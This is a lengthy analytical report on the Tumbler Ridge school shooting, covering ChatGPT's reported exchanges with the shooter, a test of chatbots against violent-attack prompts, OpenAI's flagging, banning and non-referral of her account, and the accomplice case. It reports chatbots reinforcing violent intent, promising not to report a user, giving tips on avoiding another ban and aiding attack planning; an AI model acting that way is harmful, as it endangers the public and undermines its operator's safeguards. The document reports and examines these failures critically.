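ChatGPT can also make the opposite mistake and treat a serious statement as play. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock because he is invincible. ChatGPT might treat this as play, respond with curiosity and reinforce the belief. The exchange about weapons somewhat resembles this example. Johnson quotes ChatGPT telling Van Rootselaar that she was arming herself "mentally, mechanically, logistically", and that the danger was "not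 even close" to hypothetical. A model that continued the drama without accounting for the possibility that the weapons were real could have produced this reply.

### Tests with violent prompts

The problem extended beyond one user and one company. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, published a test of popular chatbots it had run with CNN. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and, in November and December 2025, put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The imaginary users were planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the researchers based the scenarios on real types of attack in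 the United States and the European Union.

Eight of the ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. On average, the ten chatbots allowed or helped with the planning in about 75% of responses and actively discouraged violence in 12%, according to Peq42's *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation*, a post on a small website. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, ended a conversation about choosing a rifle by wishing the user a "happy (and safe) shooting".

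Reports differ on the size of the test. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, counted nine chatbots, nine scenarios and more than 700 responses, and reported that eight of the nine would help. Most of the chatbots failed in either account, so the main finding is the same.

The differences between chatbots are more informative than the average, because Claude's results show that a general-purpose chatbot could refuse most of these requests in late 2025. My AI also usually refused, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the imaginary attackers, according to Engadget. That distinction matters when interpreting OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals, because a refusal alone withholds information but doesn't address the user's intention.

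The researchers ran the test in the same months that Van Rootselaar was using her second account. They used accounts created for the test, so ChatGPT's safeguards against violent planning could evidently fail without the long history of conversation that she had built up. The test is limited, though, because "willing to help" can cover anything from general information to a usable plan, and the chatbots have changed since.

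In October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, called the teenage version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk. It failed in five key areas in extensive testing, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The rating covers the product as a whole and does not measure how it answers violent prompts.

### Other attackers who used ChatGPT

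Van Rootselaar was not the first attacker known to have used ChatGPT. Mother Jones lists three cases from the first half of 2025: a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in a suicidal attack in Las Vegas in January, a gunman at Florida State University in April, and a teenage boy who stabbed people at a school in Finland. According to the magazine, troubled people allegedly used the chatbot to dwell on their grievances and prepare for violence.

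The Florida case is the closest comparison. Follman obtained chat logs in which ChatGPT gave the defendant tactical advice just before he opened fire. On the day of her attack, Van Rootselaar also asked ChatGPT about the timing of school shootings. ChatGPT answered both users, but by then a refusal could at most have withheld a detail, because each already had a weapon and had apparently decided to attack. ChatGPT had more opportunity to make a difference in earlier conversations.

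OpenAI identified an account linked to the Florida gunman shortly after the attack and says it gave information to the police without being asked. In a lawsuit over that shooting, it has told a federal court that it could not have known what he was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Van Rootselaar, whose first account OpenAI staff had reviewed and banned.

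A fourth case shows the effect of encouragement without tactical advice. A Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. Court documents say he relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. The reassurance in the Tumbler Ridge excerpts resembles this case more than it resembles the Florida logs.

Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether someone is likely to attack, told Follman that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use to move from violent thoughts towards action. They described dangerous cases in which chatbots' tactical advice and steady encouragement sped up a person's planning before others stepped in. Their view deserves weight because they have seen such cases firsthand, but a handful of attackers among hundreds of millions of users cannot show how often ChatGPT makes violence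 more likely or how often it talks someone out of it.

All three attacks happened before OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. One of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits argues that the company therefore already knew people could use ChatGPT to plan violence.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI made some changes before the attack. With GPT-5, it introduced a training method that teaches the model to give "safe-completion" responses, such as a general answer without the dangerous detail. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar received responses of this kind. Models trained the older way tended to either refuse or answer in full, so a model that misread a user's intention could give the dangerous detail too. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* then announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem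 in steps before they reply.

In April 2026, two months after the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson told *Mother Jones* that the company had "already strengthened" its safeguards. The company gave details the next month in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). ChatGPT could now use "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about worrying things a user has said in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to recognise danger that builds gradually within one conversation.

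The company tested the changes on difficult simulated conversations. When a user's intention to harm others emerged over one long conversation, safe responses improved by 16%, compared with 50% for suicide and self-harm. When the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others. How often the updated model responds safely also depends on the earlier rate. If a model had responded safely half the time, a relative gain of 16% would bring it to 58%, and it would still fail in 42% of cases. The larger gain across several conversations is plausible, because a model without notes might have been unable to connect them.

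Safety summaries address a weakness that the excerpts suggest. Van Rootselaar mentioned weapons in one exchange and a mall in another, and a note about one exchange could have made ChatGPT more careful in the other. The summaries would have helped less after the ban, since those from her first account would presumably not have carried over to an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

On 30 October 2026, about five weeks after the first *Mother Jones* article on the conversations, OpenAI announced further limits. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if the information is available elsewhere. It will not reconstruct attacks or compare in detail how much harm they caused. Users can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims. The limits would restrict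 ChatGPT's answers to some of what Van Rootselaar asked on the day of the attack, but students, journalists and researchers would also get less complete answers.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the chatbot will be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent conversations show warning signs. Both measures respond to a pattern rather than a single message, so they are better suited to a user who returns to the same fantasy dozens of times. They were due to start reaching users within weeks, and OpenAI has promised that in early 2027 it will publish a first report on its work to prevent violence.

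Teenagers will face stricter limits. For example, ChatGPT will refuse to give them practical information about weapons and security systems even when a question looks harmless. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour. Since July 2026 it has also alerted parents when it closes their child's account over violence, if they have linked their account to the child's. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI closed her account, so such an alert could have reached a parent if they had linked their accounts. She was 18 by the time of the attack, so only the limits for adults would have applied if the system had judged her age correctly.

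## How OpenAI flagged and banned the account without telling police

OpenAI had staff who could review flagged conversations when ChatGPT's own safeguards failed. In June 2025, an automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's first account. Staff reviewed it and discussed reporting it to the police, but OpenAI banned the account without doing so. OpenAI accepts this outline but disputes the plaintiffs' claims about who made the decision and why. The public evidence is not enough to settle that dispute.

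### The flag

An automated system flagged the account before any person noticed it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the company said its systems scan for misuse, including "the possible furthering of violent activities". Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. It is unclear which messages triggered the system or whether it flagged her more than once.

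The best-known description of the flag, "gun violence activity and planning", comes from the April 2026 complaint on behalf of Maya Gebala. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged the account before anyone had read it. The phrase may therefore be the name of a category, not a conclusion by OpenAI that Van Rootselaar was planning a shooting. A category that broad would probably also catch people who only write about shootings. The phrase still helps the plaintiffs because, if the label was OpenAI's own, the reviewers saw the word "planning" when they opened the account.

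In its letter of 26 February 2026 to Solomon, the artificial intelligence minister, OpenAI ruled out only planning that was "credible and imminent". This does not exclude the possibility that the reviewers saw planning but thought it unlikely or far off.

### The review

OpenAI told Solomon that after the flag, human reviewers had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken the usage policy and whether her case warranted a referral. If that is accurate, whether to report her to the police was part of the review from the start and did not depend on an uneasy employee bringing it up.

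OpenAI did not identify the reviewers in its letter, but the plaintiffs say the reviewers belonged to the company's Intelligence and Investigations team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has confirmed that this team works with the legal department on when to report users to the police, though he was speaking about its work in general.

It is much less clear how much of the first account the reviewers read. OpenAI wrote that it made its decision "based on what we could see at that time". Staff can look up a signed-in user's stored conversations, so the reviewers could have read everything on the account, but they may have read only the conversations the system had flagged.

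Reading only the June scenarios could be very different from reading the whole account. Someone who read only the scenarios might have seen violent fiction by a seemingly anonymous teenager. The whole account also included the spring messages and probably the exchange about West Edmonton Mall.

In its letter to Solomon, OpenAI explained that it had since made its criteria more flexible because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that the reviewers in 2025 looked for all three and found at least one missing. In the published excerpts, the shooter names a target and claims to have weapons, but gives no date. If the reviewers read those exchanges, the missing date may have decided the case; otherwise, they may have seen no real target at all. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with both possibilities, which would lead to very different judgments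 about the quality of the review.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers knew her age. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the California cases, described the user as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", The Canadian Press reported. If Van Rootselaar had given her age on the first account by June 2025, the reviewers could have known they were dealing with a troubled 17-year-old. Some reviewers might take that as a sign of fantasy rather than intent, but it was also a reason to make sure an adult outside the company knew.

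### The debate and the ban

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The number comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which relied on people familiar with the matter, according to heise online's *Rampage in Canada*. The discussion itself is better supported, because OpenAI confirmed in an email on 21 February that it had considered a report, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). A dozen people is a lot for a routine ban, so staff probably found the case serious or difficult.

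Summaries of the *Journal* article disagree about who decided not to alert police. Fortune (2026) wrote that the group of employees debated making a report and "ultimately decided not to." The Decoder and heise online both wrote that management made the decision, which is close to what the plaintiffs now allege. All three outlets were summarising the same article, so the agreement between two of them is not additional evidence.

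OpenAI concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for referral to police, which at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It then banned the account for breaking its usage policy. The decisions are consistent because a user can break a rule against violent content without being about to hurt anyone.

Banning the account, however, meant that OpenAI could no longer see whether Van Rootselaar's messages became more specific. It could learn more only if she came back and it recognised her. A referral was the obvious way to connect her conversations with what the police knew. Officers had been to her home several times over her mental health but didn't know about the conversations, and OpenAI didn't know about the visits unless she had described them to ChatGPT.

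OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to the police under its current rules. This is a concession about its 2025 rules, but it does not show whether staff applied those rules correctly.

### Who made the decision

The plaintiffs' account of the decision has become more specific. In April they alleged that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders had closed the account instead. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), summarised the team's conclusion as a "credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people". The complaints of 2 September allege that the global affairs team overruled the investigators. That team, led by the veteran political strategist Chris Lehane, handles OpenAI's public relations, public policy and political relationships.

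Kwon answered in a statement to NPR. The table compares the September allegations with OpenAI's letter to Solomon and the parts of Kwon's statement that NPR published.

| Point in dispute | Plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' conclusion | A credible threat to real people | No "credible and imminent planning" |
| Investigators' advice | Report the account to the RCMP | No specific answer from Kwon |
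| Lehane's role | He or someone under him made the decision | "Absolutely false" that he was involved |
| Altman's role | He ratified the decision | No specific answer from Kwon |
| Motive | Fear of political and public relations damage | No such factors |
| Reporting line | Lehane and Altman approve referrals | Investigators report to Kwon |

The allegation against Lehane, who is not a defendant, is weaker than the headlines about it. The plaintiffs make it "on information and belief", which means they believe it but have no direct knowledge of it. American courts allow this partly because the other side often has the proof. The plaintiffs also say the person responsible could be Lehane "or someone in his chain of command".

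The quoted passage also reads like a deduction. The plaintiffs start from the claim that Lehane and Altman approve referral decisions in general, then write that "as a result" the trained investigators did not make this one. If the general claim is wrong, the conclusion has no support unless the plaintiffs have an undisclosed witness or document. They may have one, since they allege that OpenAI employees leaked the story to the *Journal*, and those employees may also have talked to lawyers.

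Kwon's denial is direct, and OpenAI would take a considerable risk by lying about something so easy to check. He says the investigators and the legal department both report to him, so clearing Lehane makes Kwon himself look more responsible for the decision. That makes his denial somewhat more believable than one that shifted the blame elsewhere. Still, he is an executive of the company the plaintiffs are suing, and he made the denial to the press, not under oath.

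The reporting line in Kwon's statement also doesn't prove that no other executive was involved, since an employee can report to one executive while another gives an opinion on a sensitive case. Kwon says Lehane was not involved at all, but the published remarks do not rule out that Altman was. They also leave open the allegation that matters most for the victims, that trained investigators wanted to call the police and somebody senior said no. If that happened, the reason for the refusal matters more than who made it.

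On one possible reading, both sides could be partly right. The law firm and the September complaint both describe the investigators as concluding that the threat was "credible", but neither quotation includes the word "imminent". OpenAI's threshold required both. The investigators may have believed that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and recommended a report, and whoever made the decision may have replied that nothing showed she would act soon. In that case, OpenAI's claim that the account fell short of the threshold would be true, and so would the plaintiffs' claim that the experts were overruled.

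If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI rejected two recommendations, a misunderstanding is less likely, because someone would have had to raise the case again after the first refusal.

Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, has broadly supported the plaintiffs' account in interviews. He told NPR that OpenAI's failure to contact the authorities did not surprise him, and that he could explain it only by "incompetence and greed". He blamed the concentration of authority over safety at the company. Marple has no part in the lawsuits, but he worked at OpenAI in 2024, so his comments are evidence of its culture as he saw it and not of who said what in June 2025. He now helps run Maiden Labs, an AI-risk non-profit, and wants laws requiring companies to report threats.

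### Evidence that is not yet public

The unsealed complaints of December 2026 reveal little about who decided not to tell police. The fight over secrecy concerned Van Rootselaar's conversations, which the press has quoted at length. They show what the reviewers might have read, but the exchanges that Johnson quotes, for example, contain nothing about the staff discussion.

The decisive evidence would be the notes that OpenAI's reviewers made on the account, any written recommendation, and the messages in which someone accepted or rejected it. The lawsuits may force the company to produce these. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent official who oversees how organisations handle personal information, has also ordered OpenAI to hand over certain documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, as The Canadian Press reported on 30 October in *OpenAI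 challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is therefore asking the public to accept its version of an internal decision while contesting an order for documents about the case, although a legal challenge is not a sign of guilt and a company may object to the scope of an order for ordinary reasons.

### The second account

OpenAI told Solomon that it had a system for identifying repeat violators, including users banned over violence who tried to create new accounts. The system did not stop Van Rootselaar, who was using a second account by about August 2025 and still had it on the day of the attack, at least six months later.

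In the letter, OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system failed to notice her, but doesn't explain how the system recognises returning users or why it missed this one. A company has good reason to keep such details from people it has banned, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the failure was careless or nearly unavoidable.

WTOP (2026) and CP24 (2026) both reported that the shooter "somehow evaded" the checks, which suggests effort or skill on her part. In its letter, OpenAI promised to get better at preventing "attempts to evade our safeguards", but it did not describe anything she had done. She may have taken steps to hide who she was, or she may simply have signed up again. The second would be a much worse failure, because no check can catch every determined person, but it should catch someone who makes no effort to hide.

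In April, the plaintiffs argued that after OpenAI closed the shooter's account in 2025, it failed to act when she created a second one and carried on as before. Maya Gebala's lawyers also want a court order that would require OpenAI, when it deactivates an account for violent misuse, to ban the user from ChatGPT as well, according to Newsday (2026).

OpenAI found the second account only after the RCMP had made Van Rootselaar's name public, which suggests that something in the account could be connected to her name. Making that connection months earlier would have been far harder, because OpenAI would have had to compare every new user with everyone it had ever banned, and many people share a name. Only OpenAI can say whether the two accounts had enough in common for an automatic comparison to have raised an alert.

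Even if nobody could have linked the two accounts, the scanner that flagged the first might have flagged the second based on its conversations. If the scanner missed the second account, part of the reason may be ChatGPT's reported tips on avoiding another ban, which MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) also noted. Alternatively, the scanner may have flagged the account and a reviewer may have dismissed the flag.

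In its February letter, OpenAI promised to periodically reassess how sensitive its automated systems should be to possible violence. The company did not say that the second account had fallen just below the threshold, but the promise makes more sense if it suspected that the threshold was set wrong. By April, OpenAI was telling reporters that it had improved its detection of repeat violators, but it gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much better the system has become.

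### What OpenAI disclosed after the attack

OpenAI had a meeting scheduled with the government of British Columbia on 11 February, the day after the killings. They had arranged it weeks earlier to discuss the company's possible interest in opening an office in Canada. According to a provincial statement reported by Global News, OpenAI asked on 12 February for a contact at the RCMP. An official passed the request to the province's director of policing, who put the company in touch with the police.

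The Canadian Press reported in *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that OpenAI did not mention its concerns about the shooter at the meeting. The province added that the company never told any member of the government that it might have evidence about the attack. That would include when it asked for the RCMP contact.

The silence at the meeting looks bad, but the people OpenAI sent to discuss office space might not have known that the killer was a former user. The province's statement does not show whether they did. By 12 February somebody at OpenAI had presumably made the connection, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to ask the officials for a police contact. Going to investigators before politicians was defensible, because potential evidence in a murder case belongs with the police. Not telling the officials why it wanted the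 contact is harder to defend.

OpenAI said nothing publicly for another eight days. On 20 February, *The Wall Street Journal* published its report, and the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). That evening, North American time, OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged and banned the account. Some reports date this to 21 February because it was already past midnight in Europe. On 21 February, OpenAI added by email that it had considered a referral and found that the account did not qualify.

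Newsday, which carried an Associated Press report, wrote that OpenAI "came forward" with this information. The plaintiffs dispute this in their April complaints, arguing that the victims found out only because employees leaked the story once they "could no longer stomach the company's silence". OpenAI's public confirmation did follow the newspaper report, which supports part of the plaintiffs' account. The leakers' motive is unproven, and so is their identity, because "people familiar with the matter" can include former employees and others outside the company.

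The first disclosures were also incomplete, as the reports of 20 and 21 February describe only the account that OpenAI had banned. The second account became public in the letter of 26 February, two days after Solomon and other federal ministers had met company representatives. Until then, a reader could have thought that Van Rootselaar had lost access to ChatGPT eight months before the attack. OpenAI says it gave the second account to the police as soon as it found it. If so, the delay in making it public did not affect the investigation.

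Eby (2026), British Columbia's premier at the time, called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by social media and AI companies. The federal ministers were disappointed after meeting with OpenAI, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, and Eby asked for his own meeting.

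In March the RCMP applied for a court order requiring OpenAI to hand over data from the shooter's ChatGPT accounts. The police stated in the application that the company was not under investigation, as CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) reported when the documents came out in August. Police often need an order before a company can lawfully release a customer's messages, so the application does not show that OpenAI was refusing to help.

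Altman's apology to the town appeared on 24 April, ten weeks after the attack and five days before the families sued in California. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

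## The alleged accomplice, the guns and earlier police contact

Others besides OpenAI had reason to worry about Van Rootselaar. US prosecutors say James Cody Bryant knew she planned to commit mass murder and helped her. The RCMP had seized guns from her home, but their owner had got them back. Hospitals had treated her several times under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and she had posted about guns and violence on other websites. These facts are relevant to judging how much ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

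### The charge against Bryant

Bryant has pleaded not guilty to the single count against her, conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country, and the allegations remain unproven. She uses female pronouns and goes by Melody, according to *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court* (Owen, 2026).

The maximum sentence is life in prison, according to The Canadian Press' *Alleged Tumbler Ridge mass shooting conspirator set to enter plea* (2026). Neil Floyd, the acting US attorney in Seattle, called the charge "novel" for a case like this (The Associated Press, *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say*, 2026). Crozier (2026) wrote in *DOJ attacks mass murder fandom culture behind school shooting* that prosecutors are testing whether they can punish people who encourage mass shootings online. Because a conspiracy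 is an agreement to commit a crime, prosecutors must prove more than that Bryant knew about the plan and kept quiet.

### The Discord messages

Bryant and Van Rootselaar met in 2023 on Omegle, a website that paired strangers at random for video chats and has since closed. They lost touch while Van Rootselaar was in an institution after setting her room on fire. Later they talked on Discord, a messaging service, including every day in the six months before the attack, according to the FBI complaint summarised in The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer’s mind in Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Van Rootselaar had two Discord accounts and two ChatGPT accounts.

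The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders Tumbler Ridge co-accused to remain in custody* (2026) reported that they exchanged nearly 74,000 messages. If most of them date from the last six months, that is about 400 a day, at least five times the rate that Hopkins's less reliable total implies for ChatGPT. The number of messages does not measure influence, but it makes it hard to describe ChatGPT as Van Rootselaar's only confidant.

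According to the complaint, Holliday reports, the shooter told Bryant in August 2025 that she wanted to commit the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history. She considered a school and large shops but preferred a mall. The complaint dates the discussion of actual preparations to between November 2025 and the day of the attack. On 6 January 2026, five weeks before the killings, she asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old high school instead of a mall. Bryant allegedly promised not to tell anyone and wrote that "people die no matter what".

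That message is the most specific warning that has become public. It identified the school that Van Rootselaar later attacked, and a person read it. Press reports of her ChatGPT conversations name two real places, both in Alberta. On the public evidence, Bryant knew something that OpenAI could not have learned from the first account in June 2025.

Prosecutors say Bryant also advised Van Rootselaar on where to carry out the attack and how to keep their messages secret, and sent her money for a lighter to set off an explosive device. The day before the attack, according to a court filing, Van Rootselaar told Bryant she did not want to go ahead unless she could "know for certain" that someone would livestream it. Minutes before the attack, Bryant allegedly agreed to handle the stream. Van Rootselaar streamed for about 20 seconds from the car.

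W. Mike Herrington, who heads the FBI's Seattle office, said nobody could know whether Van Rootselaar would have gone through with the attack if Bryant had not been willing to run the stream. Herrington has an interest in presenting Bryant's role as important. Van Rootselaar may also have set the condition to pressure a reluctant friend, and might have gone ahead anyway. But if she meant it, she needed someone with an internet connection who was willing to broadcast a massacre, and ChatGPT could not have done that for her.

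Bryant and ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar some of the same encouragement. In December 2025, she asked Bryant whether she would have "fans" after a mass murder, and Bryant replied, "I think you definitely would." ChatGPT had allegedly given her a similar answer in August. Both also assured her that they would not report her. Bryant may have been telling her what she had already heard from ChatGPT, so their effects are difficult to separate.

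The order of events is better evidence that ChatGPT had some influence of its own. Van Rootselaar told it in spring 2025 that she enjoyed thinking about mass violence, and her daily conversations with Bryant began around August. It is unclear when she and Bryant got back in touch, but if it was that summer, ChatGPT was responding to her fantasies before Bryant was. She evidently had those fantasies before she told ChatGPT about them.

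### The defence and the trial

Prosecutors accept that Bryant sometimes tried to talk Van Rootselaar out of violence. Her lawyers say the messages show that she did not want anyone to die, and that she feared a report to the authorities would make Van Rootselaar act out. They also argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what she wrote, because Van Rootselaar had not indicated an immediate intention to attack. At a hearing on 7 December, prosecutor Todd Greenberg replied that Bryant's attempts to dissuade Van Rootselaar did "not get the defendant off the hook" and that Bryant "could have stopped these murders".

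Bryant's attempts to dissuade the shooter may help either side. They suggest that Bryant did not share the aim of killing people, which matters if the prosecution has to prove an agreement. They also suggest that Bryant believed the threat was real, which would make it harder to explain allegedly sending money and promising to run the livestream as playing along. The free-speech argument is weaker against those two allegations than against the messages about fans, because sending money is an act and an agreement to commit a crime is not protected speech.

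The argument about immediacy by Bryant's lawyers resembles OpenAI's reason for not contacting the police in June 2025, but it concerns someone who read far more specific messages much closer to the attack. The comparison shows how much an attacker can disclose without giving a date, though it does not make either argument wrong.

Magistrate Judge Mary Alice Theiler denied Bryant bail on 13 October and said she had "serious mental health concerns" and problems with substance abuse. A grand jury indicted her the same week. The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026) explains that the indictment means there is probable cause to pursue the case. Convicting her would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard. She entered her plea on 22 October.

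Bryant's lawyers applied for her release in November. Judge Kymberly Evanson denied the request on 7 December, finding that no conditions would guarantee both Bryant's appearance in court and the safety of the community. The trial is due to start in December 2027. Some October reports give the date as 21 December 2026, but The Associated Press' *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting pleads not guilty* (2026) already noted that a delay was likely.

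### Why police first said she acted alone

The RCMP initially believed that Van Rootselaar had acted alone, and she was the only attacker at the house and the school. But Discord reported her conversation with Bryant to the authorities shortly after the killings, and investigators interviewed Bryant within days.

On the day of the arrest, the RCMP (2026) said it had contacted the US Department of Homeland Security within days of the attack, after receiving information from one of the online platforms the shooter used. The FBI opened its investigation soon afterwards. The RCMP said it had then limited what it told the public to protect the investigations in both countries, and that its silence "did not mean we had not determined some of these answers".

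That is a reasonable explanation for not naming a suspect. But as a result, the public went almost eight months without knowing that another person might have been involved. During that time the families filed their first lawsuits against OpenAI, and newspapers and politicians discussed ChatGPT as though it were the only other participant.

The RCMP said in October that further charges in Canada were under "active consideration". Gary Anandasangaree, the federal public safety minister, said it was too soon to tell whether they would include charges against Bryant.

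### Where the guns came from

Van Rootselaar did not legally own any guns. She had held a minor's firearms licence, which lets people aged 12 to 17 borrow an ordinary rifle or shotgun for approved purposes, but it expired in 2024. Her mother had a full licence. Canada does not require owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, so the police could not simply look up where such a gun came from.

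The police recovered two guns at the school. The RCMP (2026) first described them as a long gun and a modified handgun and said it was still determining their origin. It later called the modified weapon a rifle. A shotgun was at the house.

During a visit to the home within the previous two years, the RCMP had seized guns under Canada's Criminal Code. Their lawful owner then asked for them back and got them. The RCMP did not name the owner or make clear publicly whether police had opposed the request. A relative told *The Globe and Mail* that the guns were returned about a month before the attack.

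There are at least three accounts of how those guns relate to the ones Van Rootselaar used:

| Date | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | RCMP | It had never seized the main gun from the school or the shotgun from the house; the origin of both was unknown |
| October 2026 | US court filings | The shooter stole guns from a family safe as part of her plans |
| November 2026 | A court filing reported by Global News | The RCMP had returned a gun that she later used in the attack |

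The October and November accounts are compatible, since the owner could have put a returned gun in the safe and Van Rootselaar could have taken it from there. The February and November accounts are harder to reconcile. The RCMP's February statement did not rule out an earlier seizure of the second gun found at the school, so the accounts are consistent if the November filing refers to that gun. If it refers to the main rifle, either the filing or the RCMP's statement, made three days after the attack, is wrong. A serial number could settle the question, but Canadian officials have been reluctant to discuss the weapons, and a minister said in October that naming them would be irresponsible.

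Van Rootselaar joined a web forum about five months before the attack and posted photographs of guns there, including a rifle of the same model the FBI says she used. If the seized guns came back only in January 2026, as the relative said, she either had access to other guns in the meantime or posted older pictures. The relative may also have been wrong about the date.

If the relative was right, the timing also matters for judging OpenAI. The last police visit to the home was in spring 2025, so police seized the guns then or earlier. They would still have had them in June 2025, when OpenAI staff were debating a referral. A report that a teenager in that house was describing gun violence to a chatbot might have given the RCMP grounds to oppose returning the guns. Nobody can know whether that opposition would have succeeded, or whether she would have found another gun.

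The FBI says the rifle had a 3D-printed part, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on such accessories. If the advice concerned that part, it would be the most direct known link between the chatbot's replies and the killings.

### Police visits and hospital stays

British Columbia's Mental Health Act allows police to take a person in crisis to a doctor and hospitals to admit patients without their consent. Police had apprehended Van Rootselaar under the act before the attack, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits against OpenAI unfold alongside new details*.

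The best-documented crisis was in October 2023, when Van Rootselaar was 16. She wrote online that after taking psychedelic mushrooms she had "a complete break from reality" and did irrational things. A family friend whose child died in the attack said Van Rootselaar had tried to set a mattress on fire and burn the house down. That year she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George, a city several hours' drive away.

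According to the FBI complaint, she became angrier and more suicidal after her time in the institution. She often talked about shooting relatives and other people, and said they had mistreated her. The complaint draws heavily on her messages to Bryant, so it does not show that her doctors heard any of this. Her medical records are not public.

The police last visited the home in spring 2025 over her mental health, including self-harm. The plaintiffs say she was telling ChatGPT about her violent thoughts that spring, but officers responding to self-harm would have had no particular reason to ask about attacks on strangers.

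Most people who have been in hospital for mental illness never attack anyone, so her history alone was not enough to predict a mass shooting. A fire at home, repeated crises and guns in the household were together a more specific warning. The RCMP evidently recognised some of that danger when it seized the guns. One of the most important unanswered questions about the public bodies involved is what changed, if anything, before the guns were returned.

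### Leaving school

British Columbia requires children to attend school until they are 16. Van Rootselaar left at about 14, and apparently nobody stepped in to keep her there. After that, no teacher or school counsellor saw her regularly during the years when her mental health was at its worst.

Her motive for choosing the school is uncertain. RCMP Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald said police had no information that other students had bullied her. He also said she did not target particular people there. In her January message to Bryant, she blamed the school for having "messed up" her education and that of a relative. Both accounts can be true, because she could have resented the school without having a grudge against anyone still there. The students she killed were 12 and 13 and would have been in primary school when she left.

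### Other websites

Van Rootselaar also left signs of her interest in guns and killing on several websites:

- **YouTube:** She posted videos of herself shooting. In about 2022 her mother recommended the channel on social media as being about hunting, self-reliance and guns.
- **TikTok:** An account that used her name and the same profile picture reposted videos about a person who had killed six people at a school in Nashville in 2023.
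- **Roblox:** On this platform, where users build games for each other, she made a simulation of a mall shooting, according to the company.
- **A gore forum:** In about September 2025 she joined a website for videos of real deaths and injuries. Several other mass shooters had used it, and she looked at the profile of one of them.

Each of these is weak evidence on its own. Gun videos are ordinary in a region where many people hunt, and plenty of video games involve shooting. But an attack on a mall came up on Roblox, in her conversations with ChatGPT and in her messages to Bryant, which makes it look more like a lasting preoccupation than a passing fantasy, though no single company could see all three.

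Published accounts mention no report to the police from any of these services before the attack. Discord made its report afterwards, and it is unclear whether its staff or automated systems had noticed the messages earlier. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had read at least some of Van Rootselaar's conversations and decided to ban her.

### Security at the school

According to the FBI complaint, Van Rootselaar first tried a locked door at the school, then walked along the building and found an unlocked one. Locked doors inside limited where she could go, so a locked side entrance might have delayed her. Even a short delay could have mattered, because the police were two minutes away once someone had called them. But a lock might not have kept her out, since she was armed and carrying an explosive device.

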